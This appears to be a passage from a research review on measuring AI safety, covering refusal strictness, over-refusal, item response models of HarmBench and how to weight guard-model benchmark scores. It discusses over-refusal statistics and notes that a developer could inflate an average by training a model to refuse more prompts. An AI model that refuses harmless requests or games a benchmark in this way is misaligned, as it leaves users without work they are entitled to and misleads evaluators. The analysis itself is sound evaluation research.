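The evidence is strong for more than one trait but weaker for exactly three. One variant of a standard test for the number of factors gives only two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the answers to single items, and checked how well these predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fitting. A second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but two traits did best on a criterion that penalises complexity. The researchers say they can't decide between two and three.

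The clearest factor is labeled refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where models earn points for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

The other two factors are harder to interpret. This is how the benchmarks group, along with the way each one scores answers:

| Benchmark | Factor | Scoring method |
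|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal strictness | Language model as judge |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal strictness | Fine-tuned language model |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusal strictness | Language model as judge |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Refusal strictness, reversed | Language model as judge |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers |
| Do-Not-Answer | Truthfulness | Trained classifier |
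| AdvBench | Contextual harm | Matching of set phrases |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching of set phrases |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test whether a model refuses harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but their scoring differs. HarmBench and the other three benchmarks in the strictness group are the only ones that use a language model to judge the answers. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are the only ones that look for set phrases, and they form a separate factor. A model that declines in unusual words could score badly on both, even if its answers are safe.

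"Contextual harm" may therefore partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. This would be easy to test by rescoring the saved AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge and running the analysis again. If AdvBench then joined the strictness group, little of the third factor would remain. Strictness seems better supported, since Desai and colleagues found the same opposition between refusal and over-refusal, though a weaker one, with different models and benchmarks.

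### How an average hides strictness

These two invented models have the kind of opposed scores that this factor produces. Each score is the percentage of items on which the model did what the benchmark rewards.

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Mean without SORRY-Bench | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 40 | 65 | 73 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 60 |

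The two models are 40 points apart on every benchmark. Averaging only HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard gives them the same score. Including SORRY-Bench, which adds almost no information beyond HarmBench, puts A ahead by 13 points. A developer could exploit this by training a model to refuse an additional 10% of all prompts, which would add 10 points to two benchmarks, take 10 from the third and raise the average by about 3.

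Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages on both grounds. They also show that reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing counts as a success on all three benchmarks, raises the mean correlation from −0.18 to 0.78. The average is then a good measure of one trait, but nobody should try to maximise it, because a model that refuses everything gets the top score.

The strength of the trade-off depends on the models and the benchmarks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. If the models differed mainly in strictness, the correlation would be strongly negative. Sampling error with 21 models gives a range of about −0.46 to 0.41, which excludes a strongly negative value such as −0.7. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still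 complied with 12% of harmful ones. A sample that includes models like this, which do badly on both measures, will show less of a trade-off.

### HarmBench taken apart

Even if different benchmarks measure different traits, a single benchmark might measure just one. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks. Four of the five could plausibly measure what they call harmful refusal, the tendency to decline dangerous requests. On three of those four, models pass 92% to 94% of items, which leaves too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they pass 67%.

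Stewart and colleagues had answers from 81 models to 398 items. Two language models had graded each answer, and it counted as a pass only if both gave it full marks. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted several item response models to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden results. They used log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the item response model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and giving every result a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. The last column converts each log-loss back into a typical probability.

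| Model of the answers | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, equal discrimination (Rasch) | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 figure probably comes from a failed fit. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit its training data at least as well. Judging by the published fit statistics, it did much worse, with a training log-loss of about 0.47 against 0.31 for the Rasch model. Stewart and colleagues use 0.322 as the best case for a single trait, which is the fair figure to compare with 0.258. The three-trait model did best on all five random splits of the data.

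The three types of request are standard (199 direct requests), contextual (99 requests set in a longer scenario) and copyright (100 requests for protected text). Standard and contextual ability correlate at 0.785. Copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, probably because whether a chatbot reproduces a song's lyrics depends partly on whether it memorised them. Most of the gap between one trait and several seems to come from the copyright requests. Without them, moving from one trait to two lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability given to the actual result by about one percentage point.

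Copyright items could easily follow a different pattern from other items for guard models too, because not every guard's policy covers copyright. Memorisation shouldn't matter for guards, since they don't have to reproduce anything.

### Items that favour one developer's models

A test item shows differential item functioning when it is easier for one group than for another, even among test-takers of the same ability. For example, a reading test with a passage about cricket may be easier for pupils who know the game than for equally good readers who don't. A difference between the groups' average scores isn't enough to show this, because one group may read better.

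Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used the idea to compare translations of the same harmful prompts. They looked for prompts that models handled much less safely in one language than that language's general difficulty would predict. Six of the extreme cases were severe mistranslations. In one, a question about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming it up, which models have no reason to refuse.

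Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. For example, if 8 of 10 OpenAI models in a band pass an item (odds of 4 to 1) and 3 of 6 Anthropic models do (even odds), the odds ratio is 4. They then pooled each item's ratios across the bands. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no developer effect, and flagged an item only if its pooled ratio was more extreme than every item's ratio in 95% of the simulations.

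Matching models on a single HarmBench score flagged 13 items, while matching them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability flagged only one. Combining different abilities into one score can produce such flags even if nothing is odd about any single item. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's are better at refusing contextual ones. Models with equal totals will then differ on both kinds of item, in opposite directions.

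I would put less weight on the fall from 13 flagged items to 1 than its size suggests. The separate ability scores come from the same items being tested, so they can absorb a real difference between the developers, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. A looser threshold, applied to each item separately, flagged 94 items under the single score and 50 under the three separate ones, while chance alone would give about 20. Separating the abilities removes much of the developer effect but apparently not all of it.

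The same test compared closed models with openly downloadable ones and flagged no items after matching, although the average pass rate was 78% for closed models and 51% for downloadable ones.

### The models decide how many factors appear

Factor analysis works on differences between models. If every model in a sample refuses nearly all bomb-making requests, the tendency to refuse them can't appear as a factor. Adding some models without safety training could make it the largest factor.

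Unlike the two studies above, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is "primarily unidimensional". They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. The first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second, above their rule-of-thumb minimum of 3. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline.

But the 61 configurations are 16 models from five companies, most of them run at four randomness settings. The settings hardly matter, since 99.7% of the variation in estimated ability lies between models, so the sample effectively contains about 16 models. Both datasets also consist mainly of harmful requests, which a model can pass by refusing everything, so the single factor could well be strictness. That interpretation is consistent with the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

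Zhang and colleagues also cite interpretability research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, though other studies they cite found further directions besides the main one. This research is closer to what Borsboom and colleagues ask for, because it is about causes inside one model. Correlations across models can't show those causes. Companies that train hard against one kind of harm probably train hard against others too, which would make the scores rise together even if each kind had its own mechanism.

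Related models are a problem in larger samples too. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection, 36 are Alibaba's Qwen models and 19 come from Mistral. If a company reuses its refusal training data, scores on items like those in the data will rise and fall together across all its models. The reused data can therefore produce a pattern that looks like an underlying trait.

The share of variance explained is a poor guide too. Wang and colleagues found that the first component of their agent-safety and capability scores explained 48.7% of the variance, slightly more than the single factor in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data. They then shuffled the scores within each column, which destroys any real relation between columns, and the first component still explained about a third. When they used ranks instead of raw scores, the share for the unshuffled data fell to 40.8%, no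 longer clearly above what random data can produce. They did not infer a common safety factor.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with one component explaining 95% of the variance across 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models. If the data have a row for each task and a column for each model, as the description suggests, the component shows that the same tasks are hard for all ten models. That would not establish a single trait, since pupils also tend to find the same exam questions hard whether the exam tests one ability or five.

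### When a total still works

A total score can still be useful when there is more than one factor. HarmBench has about twice as many standard items as either contextual or copyright items. If the three abilities have equal spread and correlate as Stewart and colleagues reported, a total with those weights correlates at 0.93 with standard ability, 0.91 with contextual ability and 0.72 with copyright ability. Someone who mainly cares about direct requests can therefore use the total with little loss, but a publisher worried about copyright would do better to look at the copyright items.

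For two scores that correlate at −0.7, like refusal and over-refusal, the same calculation gives a correlation of only 0.39 between their average and each score. The number of factors matters less here than whether they are positively correlated.

A one-trait model can also be useful when it's only roughly right. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits one to each of six safety benchmarks and uses it to choose the most informative items for each AI model. On benchmarks whose items differ a lot in discrimination, this cuts the number of items by a factor of about 100. That reduction is weak evidence that each benchmark measures one trait, because a shorter exam could also reproduce the total score on a test that combines algebra and Spanish.

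### What a study of guards would need

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis or an item response study of guard models. Either would require at least a table of verdicts from many guards on the same harmful and harmless items.

How each item is scored would matter a lot. Items are usually scored by whether the guard's verdict matches the dataset's label, so a stricter guard gets more harmful items right and more harmless ones wrong. Summing scores over equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, as balanced accuracy in effect does, mostly cancels out the effect of strictness. The analysis would then have to test whether the remaining differences between guards reflect one ability.

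Researchers could instead ignore the labels and record only whether each guard flagged each item, so they wouldn't first have to decide whose labels are right. In the two-parameter formula, θ would then be the guard's strictness, and b the strictness at which a guard has an even chance of flagging the item. Blatant requests would have a low b and borderline ones a high b. This model can fit well only if guards mostly agree on which items are worse, so its fit would test whether harms lie on a single scale of severity. It would fit poorly if the guards' policies covered different categories.

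The best released data come from Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026). Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, half of them harmful, and published every verdict and confidence score. But only nine general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards judged the items, and 13 systems are far too few for an item response model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed extra statistical assumptions even with their much larger collection. Without those assumptions, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half of the models kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half.

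In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Across the nine general-purpose models, those with more false alarms tended to have fewer misses (rank correlation −0.73). If dedicated guards behave similarly, strictness would probably be the largest factor in their verdicts.

Enough guards exist for a better study, though fewer than the leaderboards suggest. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 guards, but all the harmless items in their pool come from one dataset. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 systems, five of which are versions of Llama Guard. GuardBench, a public leaderboard, lists scores only for groups of datasets, and these can't replace verdicts on single items.

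The easiest next step would be to run every available guard on Hu's fixed list of items. Thirty or so distinct guards would still be too few to fit a model with two parameters for each of 1,400 items, but they might be enough for a factor analysis of a dozen scores, each covering one kind of harm in one dataset. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes should count as one guard, because entering them as two would build a difference in strictness into the sample, which would then show up in the results.

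## Can the average be defended as an index instead of a measurement?

If several traits drive safety scores, the mean of those scores can't measure a single trait. Someone who publishes the mean could reply that it is meant as an index. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and haircuts without assuming that one hidden quantity moves all three. It is useful because people want to know what a typical household pays. A guard's average F1 may be the same kind of index.

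### Totals with and without a common cause

Researchers who design questionnaires distinguish two kinds of total. In reflective measurement, a trait causes the scores:

score = λ × trait + error

Here λ is how strongly the trait affects that score. Melancholia, for example, causes tiredness, low mood and poor sleep, so these symptoms should correlate. Adding up their scores makes sense because the errors tend to cancel.

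In formative measurement, the chosen parts and their weights define the total:

total = γ₁ × part 1 + γ₂ × part 2 + …

Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, give life stress as an example. Its parts might be job loss, divorce and bereavement. These needn't correlate, and dropping bereavement from a questionnaire because it correlates poorly with job loss would make the questionnaire worse.

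So the weak correlations that Desai and colleagues found between safety benchmarks don't count against an index. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. That average is incoherent as a measurement, and even 25 well-chosen test items recover it only roughly (a correlation of 0.79). But developers want models that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so an index should probably include both behaviors.

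Treating the average as an index has a drawback, because its meaning then depends on which datasets it includes. A thermometer still measures temperature if you replace its mercury with another liquid, but, as *Indexing vs. Measuring* points out, taking all electronics out of a price index changes what it is an index of. Similarly, a guard's average over seven datasets and its average over the five with harmless prompts are different indexes, and neither is a more accurate estimate of the same thing.

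### The Apgar score

One of the most successful indexes in medicine is the score that Apgar (1953), in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, introduced for judging a baby's condition one minute after birth. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs: heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. In her first series of births, the total separated babies at high and low risk very well:

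| Score | Infants | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 65 | 9 (14%) |
| 3 to 7 | 182 | 2 (1.1%) |
| 8 to 10 | 772 | 1 (0.13%) |

*Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China* supports this with much larger numbers. About 47% of babies who scored 3 or less at both one and five minutes died, compared with 0.05% of those who scored at least 7 both times.

The five signs tend to go together, since a baby's colour depends on its breathing and heartbeat. They could all be effects of a single cause, such as a lack of oxygen, but the score is useful either way. Apgar kept colour in the score even though she noticed that many babies got no points for it and excellent scores for everything else.

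The equal weights are also wrong, strictly speaking. Apgar thought heart rate was the most important sign and colour by far the least satisfactory. According to *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, she left the signs unweighted because she wanted a score that staff could work out easily while caring for the baby. Mense, Nögel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the postnatal condition*, checked the signs in 2,093 newborns, most of them very premature. Colour at one minute correlated at only 0.21 with the number of resuscitation measures at five minutes, while the other signs correlated at 0.44 to 0.52. But the equal weights made little difference to prediction. All five signs together scored 0.83 for predicting which babies would need chest compressions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the best three scored 0.82.

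Mense and colleagues could check the weights because they had an outcome to check them against. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* argues that an index of unlike parts makes sense only relative to such a criterion. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation. The weights that best predict how long people live may differ from those that best predict how happy they are, and the name "socioeconomic status" doesn't determine which to use, even with "overall" added.

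None of the guard evaluations described so far compares the average F1 with what happened after someone installed the guard, so the case for the average has to rest on which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them.

### The best case for mean F1

The strongest argument for the average has four premises:

1. Every dataset in the suite tests something that matters to the people who use guards.
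2. Equal weights express roughly how much each dataset matters.
3. A point of F1 is worth the same on every dataset.
4. Someone has to make a decision that requires a single number.

If all four are true, people should prefer the guard with the highest mean, whether or not the datasets share a common trait.

Premise 1 is plausible for a cloud provider with many customers, but it can easily be false for a single customer. An index usually combines things that its users want more of, such as a stronger heartbeat in a newborn. But a company that teaches sex education wants its guard to pass answers that a strict dataset labels harmful, and a guard with a perfect F1 on that dataset would block the company's lessons.

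### What equal weights imply

Equal weights are a reasonable default. Avila and colleagues cite the advice to use them when no theory suggests otherwise, and the original designers of the Human Development Index deliberately gave equal weight to longevity, education and standard of living. But those designers first decided which things to weigh. The Qwen Team's suite gives equal weight to datasets, not to harms.

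Avila and colleagues warn that an index with several indicators for one aspect implicitly gives that aspect extra weight. The two Aegis datasets make up two sevenths of the prompt average, and BeaverTails and Think, which share the same prompts, make up two sevenths of the response average. If someone published a lightly edited copy of HarmBench and evaluators added it to the suite, the harms in HarmBench would count nearly twice as much, even though nothing about those harms had changed.

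A harm that appears in only one taxonomy gets very little weight in the average, and that weight can even be negative. Suppose that phishing makes up a tenth of the harmful prompts in one dataset. A guard that ignores phishing but makes no other mistakes gets an F1 of 94.7 there, a loss of 5.3 points. Now suppose that three of the other datasets don't cover fraud, so they label requests for phishing emails as harmless. Half of the prompts in each are harmful, and 5% of the harmless half are requests for phishing emails. A guard that flags those requests but makes no other mistakes gets 97.6 on each of the three, a total loss of 7.3 points. The average then favours the guard that ignores phishing, which surely nobody intended.

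Other weights are at least as easy to defend as equal ones. The operator of a public chatbot might give half the weight to ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real users. Someone who distrusts prompts written for a test might give two thirds of the weight to ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation together. Here is how two guards from the Qwen Team's table would do:

| Weights | WildGuard-7B | NemoGuard-8B |
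|---|---|---|
| Equal for all seven datasets | 85.8 | 82.9 |
| Equal, but the two Aegis sets share one vote | 85.9 | 82.7 |
| Half for ToxicChat, the rest shared equally | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Two thirds for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation | 78.1 | 80.4 |

Merging the Aegis datasets changes almost nothing, because WildGuard scores higher than NemoGuard on one and lower on the other. But NemoGuard has the higher average once ToxicChat gets more than about 46% of the weight, and a chatbot operator could reasonably choose a weight above or below that.

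### A point of F1 isn't always worth the same

Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On ToxicChat, which has about 2,490 harmless prompts, lowering its false-positive rate to 4% would remove 25 false alarms and raise its F1 by about 2.5 points. To gain as much on HarmBench, it would have to catch about 10 more of the 239 harmful requests. The average therefore gives equal weight to 25 fewer false alarms on ToxicChat and 10 more catches on HarmBench. That weighting might be sensible, but no one chose it, since it follows from the two base rates and the formula for F1.

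One repair is to rescale each score so that 0 is the F1 for flagging every prompt and 100 is a perfect F1. This is impossible for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, where flagging every prompt already gives a perfect F1. On the other five datasets, the rescaled averages put WildGuard ahead of NemoGuard, 53 to 51, while the unscaled averages put it behind, 80.4 to 81.3. Most of the change comes from Aegis, where flagging every prompt scores 78.7, so WildGuard's 8-point lead there covers more than a third of the remaining scale.

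Both scales are defensible, so the data can't determine which guard is ahead on these five datasets. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* likewise objects that standardising the parts of an index makes the numbers look alike but doesn't justify adding them.

### One choice doesn't require one number

A company that has to choose one guard could rule out every guard that blocks more than 1% of its harmless requests, then take the remaining one with the highest recall on the harms it cares about. Even in the delivery room, where staff have seconds to decide, recent guidelines rely on heart rate, breathing and muscle tone instead of the full Apgar score, as Mense and colleagues note.

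A provider that ships one default guard to everyone has a better case for needing a single number. But it can calculate its own weighted average from the separate scores, so it doesn't need the same number as every other provider. Only people who make leaderboards need a single published number.

### When the mean is an expected value

There is one situation in which an average over datasets is exactly the right quantity. Suppose a share p of a provider's traffic resembles a given dataset, and the provider knows the average cost per request of the guard's errors on that dataset. Then

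expected cost per request = sum over datasets of p × cost

The unweighted mean of seven scores gives the same order as ranking the guards by expected loss if each dataset represents a seventh of the traffic and each score falls linearly as loss rises, at the same rate on every dataset.

The seven prompt datasets don't come close to meeting the first condition. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench would together make up 29% of the traffic, and all of those requests would be harmful.

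F1 also fails the second condition, because the weight it gives a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the score. As the comparison of two judges showed, under F1 one extra catch makes up for 2/F1 − 1 extra false alarms. For WildGuard, that is 1.8 false alarms on ToxicChat and 1.2 on WildGuardTest. But missing a harmful request doesn't become less serious because the guard is better at catching others, and hardly anyone who runs a guard thinks a miss is only slightly worse than a false alarm.

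The alternative is to put the costs in directly. Let m be the cost of missing a harmful request and b the cost of blocking a harmless one. Then

expected cost per request = π(1 − r)m + (1 − π)fb

where π is now the share of harmful requests in the product's own traffic. Take the earlier example of guard A, with 95% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, and guard B, with 75% and 3%. The table shows their costs on 10,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful, counting each false alarm as 1:

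| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Cost if m = 2 | Cost if m = 10 | Cost if m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 25 | 1,900 | 1,950 | 2,150 | 3,150 |
| Guard B | 125 | 285 | 535 | 1,535 | 6,535 |
| No guard | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, guard A is worse than having no guard. F1 can't show this, because having no guard always scores zero.

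People often object that they can't put a number on the cost of a missed request. They usually don't have to. Guard A is cheaper than guard B if a miss costs more than

m/b = (1 − π)/π × (difference in f) / (difference in r)

times as much as a false alarm. That is about 16 when 5% of requests are harmful and about 850 when one in a thousand is. The company only has to decide which side of that number it is on, and for many products the answer will be obvious.

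The formula requires r and f for requests like the company's own, which a benchmark may not provide. It also treats all misses as equally bad, so a product with several kinds of harm needs a separate share, recall and cost for each.

### Weighting by how often each harm occurs

Few benchmarks supply the numbers for such a calculation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, most of which test chatbots or other language models, not guards. Of the 210, 79% use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the levels by citing research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the counts as rough trends.

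They propose multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They take refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, this gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
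|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the refusal rates and the results for sexual content and violence, which makes violence appear to be ten times as common a problem as sexual content. The main text's figures also don't multiply correctly, because a failure rate of 15.2% on 5.93% of requests gives about 900 failures per 100,000 requests, not the roughly 120 printed there.

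Yu and colleagues say that their method preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but it can fail when someone adds the categories up. Here are two other models from the appendix:

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal rate over the four categories | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Sexual requests not refused, per 100,000 | 1,850 | 1,174 |
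| Other harmful requests not refused, per 100,000 | 150 | 193 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,368 |

Claude 3 Opus looks safer than Llama 3 8B with equal weights but much less safe with prevalence weights. Sexual content makes up 86% of the harmful requests in the four categories, so the prevalence-weighted total is mostly a score for refusing sexual content. If a failure in any of the other three categories is more than about 15 times as bad as one involving sexual content, Claude 3 Opus comes out ahead again. That seems a reasonable view of violent extremism and self-harm, so weighting by prevalence but not severity isn't obviously better than weighting equally.

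Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to include severity too, and work through a copyright example. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests by the share of real requests that use a jailbreak, the chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit, the number of requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. For a platform with 1,000 daily users, this gives an expected cost of around $10,000 a year. They present this only as an illustration, and the award figure is probably too low. It is a mean on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, enormous awards, but an expected cost needs the ordinary mean. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary mean is about 13 times higher.

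The prevalence formula also leaves out false alarms, so a chatbot that refuses everything has a calibrated frequency of zero in every category. To use the formula for guards, an evaluator would have to add a penalty for blocking harmless requests, which would turn it into the expected-cost formula.

### Ranks instead of scores

If points on different datasets aren't comparable, an evaluator can use ranks instead, ranking the classifiers on each dataset and averaging each classifier's ranks. Janez Demšar recommended rank-based methods in an influential 2006 article on comparing classifiers over many datasets. Averaging ranks removes the need for premise 3, because second place means the same thing on ToxicChat as on HarmBench.

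Ranking also discards the size of every difference. On HarmBench, LlamaGuard3-8B scores 0.1 points above WildGuard, and WildGuard scores 23.7 points above NemoGuard, but each gap counts as one rank. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for comparing two classifiers, keeps a little more information by ranking the differences. For WildGuard and NemoGuard it gives a p-value of 0.69, so the seven datasets provide no real evidence that either guard is generally better. For Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 the p-value is 0.016, the lowest possible with seven datasets.

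A guard's average rank also depends on which other guards are in the table. Between WildGuard and NemoGuard alone, WildGuard has the better average rank, 1.43 to 1.57. Adding three versions of Llama Guard that all score the same as LlamaGuard3-8B changes WildGuard's average to 2.50 and NemoGuard's to 2.43, so NemoGuard moves ahead although neither guard's scores have changed. The new guards land between the two on OpenAI Moderation, where WildGuard does worst, and push WildGuard down three places. This could happen in practice, since *Poly-Guard* included five versions of Llama Guard in its comparison.

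Combining datasets' rankings of guards is like combining voters' rankings of candidates, a problem studied in social choice theory. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking can do all of the following: respect unanimous preferences, ignore other candidates when comparing two, and avoid letting one voter decide everything. Counting wins between each pair of guards ignores the other guards, but it can produce a cycle. If three datasets rank the guards ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three datasets.

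Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so it doesn't cover an average of scores, but averaging assumes that the scores are comparable. No rank-based method corrects for the choice of datasets, so two nearly identical datasets still count as two.

### How strong is a claim to be the best?

A more modest approach is to keep the average and check how much it supports. Oh (2026), in *Position*, did this for ten public leaderboards in areas such as language, speech and forecasting. For each pair among the top models (usually the top 20), Oh asked three things about the one with the better average:

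- Is its average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across datasets?
- Does it win on more than 60% of the datasets?
- Would someone have to remove more than 20% of the datasets to erase its lead?

The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% to 75%. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, the ones people argue about. Using more of MMLU's 57 subjects didn't help. For the same forecasting models and datasets, switching from absolute error to squared error, which lets a few bad datasets dominate, raised the share of failing pairs from 62% to 75%.

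The same tests are easy to run on guards:

| | WildGuard over NemoGuard | Llama Guard 3 over Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead divided by its standard deviation | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| Datasets won | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Fewest datasets to remove to erase the lead | 1 of 7 | No removal is enough |

WildGuard passes the first test and fails the other two. Llama Guard 3 passes all three easily.

The thresholds are conventions, and failing a test doesn't prove that the average is wrong. A buyer who worries mostly about the requests in HarmBench, for example, should want that dataset to decide the result. Oh deliberately leaves open whether a failure comes from weak evidence or from datasets that test different things.

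Oh proposes that authors match their wording to the result, for instance by writing that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of calling it state of the art, and that they report how often it wins. For the two guards, they would say that WildGuard has the higher average on these seven datasets and wins on four of them, and that its lead comes from HarmBench.

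## Can the datasets be made comparable before they are combined?

Careful wording keeps people from reading too much into an average, but the datasets still differ. Some researchers have tried to remove the differences before averaging by giving every dataset the same base rate, relabelling everything under one taxonomy, or showing the guard the written policy behind the labels.

| Repair | What it equalises | What can still differ |
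|---|---|---|
| Balance harmful and harmless items | Base rate | Definitions of harm, strictness, kinds of items |
| Relabel everything | Taxonomy and label guideline | Kinds of items, and how well each guard's own policy fits the new one |
| Give the guard the policy | The guard's access to the rules | How hard each policy is to apply, and how much of it the evaluator supplies |

### Equal base rates, original labels

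Hu took the first approach in Safety-Flag, balancing harmful and harmless items from seven benchmarks and keeping the source labels. The benchmarks are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, Ethics (actions that people judged moral or immoral), ToxiGen (statements about groups of people) and ToxiChat (Reddit conversations, a different dataset from ToxicChat). General-purpose models all answer the same multiple-choice question, with (A) for flag and (B) for don't flag.

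If half the items in every benchmark are harmful, flagging everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on each one. That makes scores easier to compare, but a bad moderator can still get a high F1. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items, gets about 0.67, no better than flagging everything. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of the harmful ones, gets about 0.59. Hu instead ranks models by macro-F1, the mean of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. Flagging everything then gets 0.33, Llama 0.44 and OLMo 0.64.

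Equal base rates also don't have to be 50%, and the choice matters. Here are the average error rates of four dedicated guards in Hu's data, with the F1 scores they imply at two base rates:

| | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed | F1 at π = 0.5 | F1 at π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Aegis 7B (NVIDIA) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.77 | 0.51 |
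| ShieldGemma-9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.65 | 0.45 |

WildGuard leads at 50%, and Llama Guard 3 leads at 5%. The averages exclude Ethics because Hu considers moral judgement outside what guards are built to do. WildGuard and Aegis 7B were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name, which probably raises their scores.

To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, 25 from each benchmark except ToxiGen. Their kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87, and their kappa with each other was 0.92. This is decent evidence that one broad idea of harm can reproduce most of the labels, although the models may have seen these public datasets in training.

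Aegis is the exception. The judges' kappas with its labels were only 0.68 and 0.61, but their kappa with each other was 0.91. With 25 items, those figures are possible only if both judges disagreed with the Aegis label on the same four items, and in the same direction. Claude also disagreed on a fifth. The kappas don't show whether the judges were stricter or more lenient than Aegis, but such a consistent gap looks more like a difference in strictness than random labelling mistakes. Balancing the classes does not remove the gap.

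Error rates still vary widely between benchmarks. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails and 16% of those in XSTest. Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless items in BeaverTails and 65% of those in Aegis. Each percentage is based on about 100 items, so sampling error can't explain gaps that large.

### A stable ranking can still mislead

The five ranked models stayed in the same order when Hu dropped any one of the seven benchmarks. This is evidence of reliability, meaning that a similar test would give a similar result, but the check was easy to pass. Llama is 0.20 behind OLMo, and if the overall score is a mean over the seven benchmarks, removing one couldn't have closed that gap.

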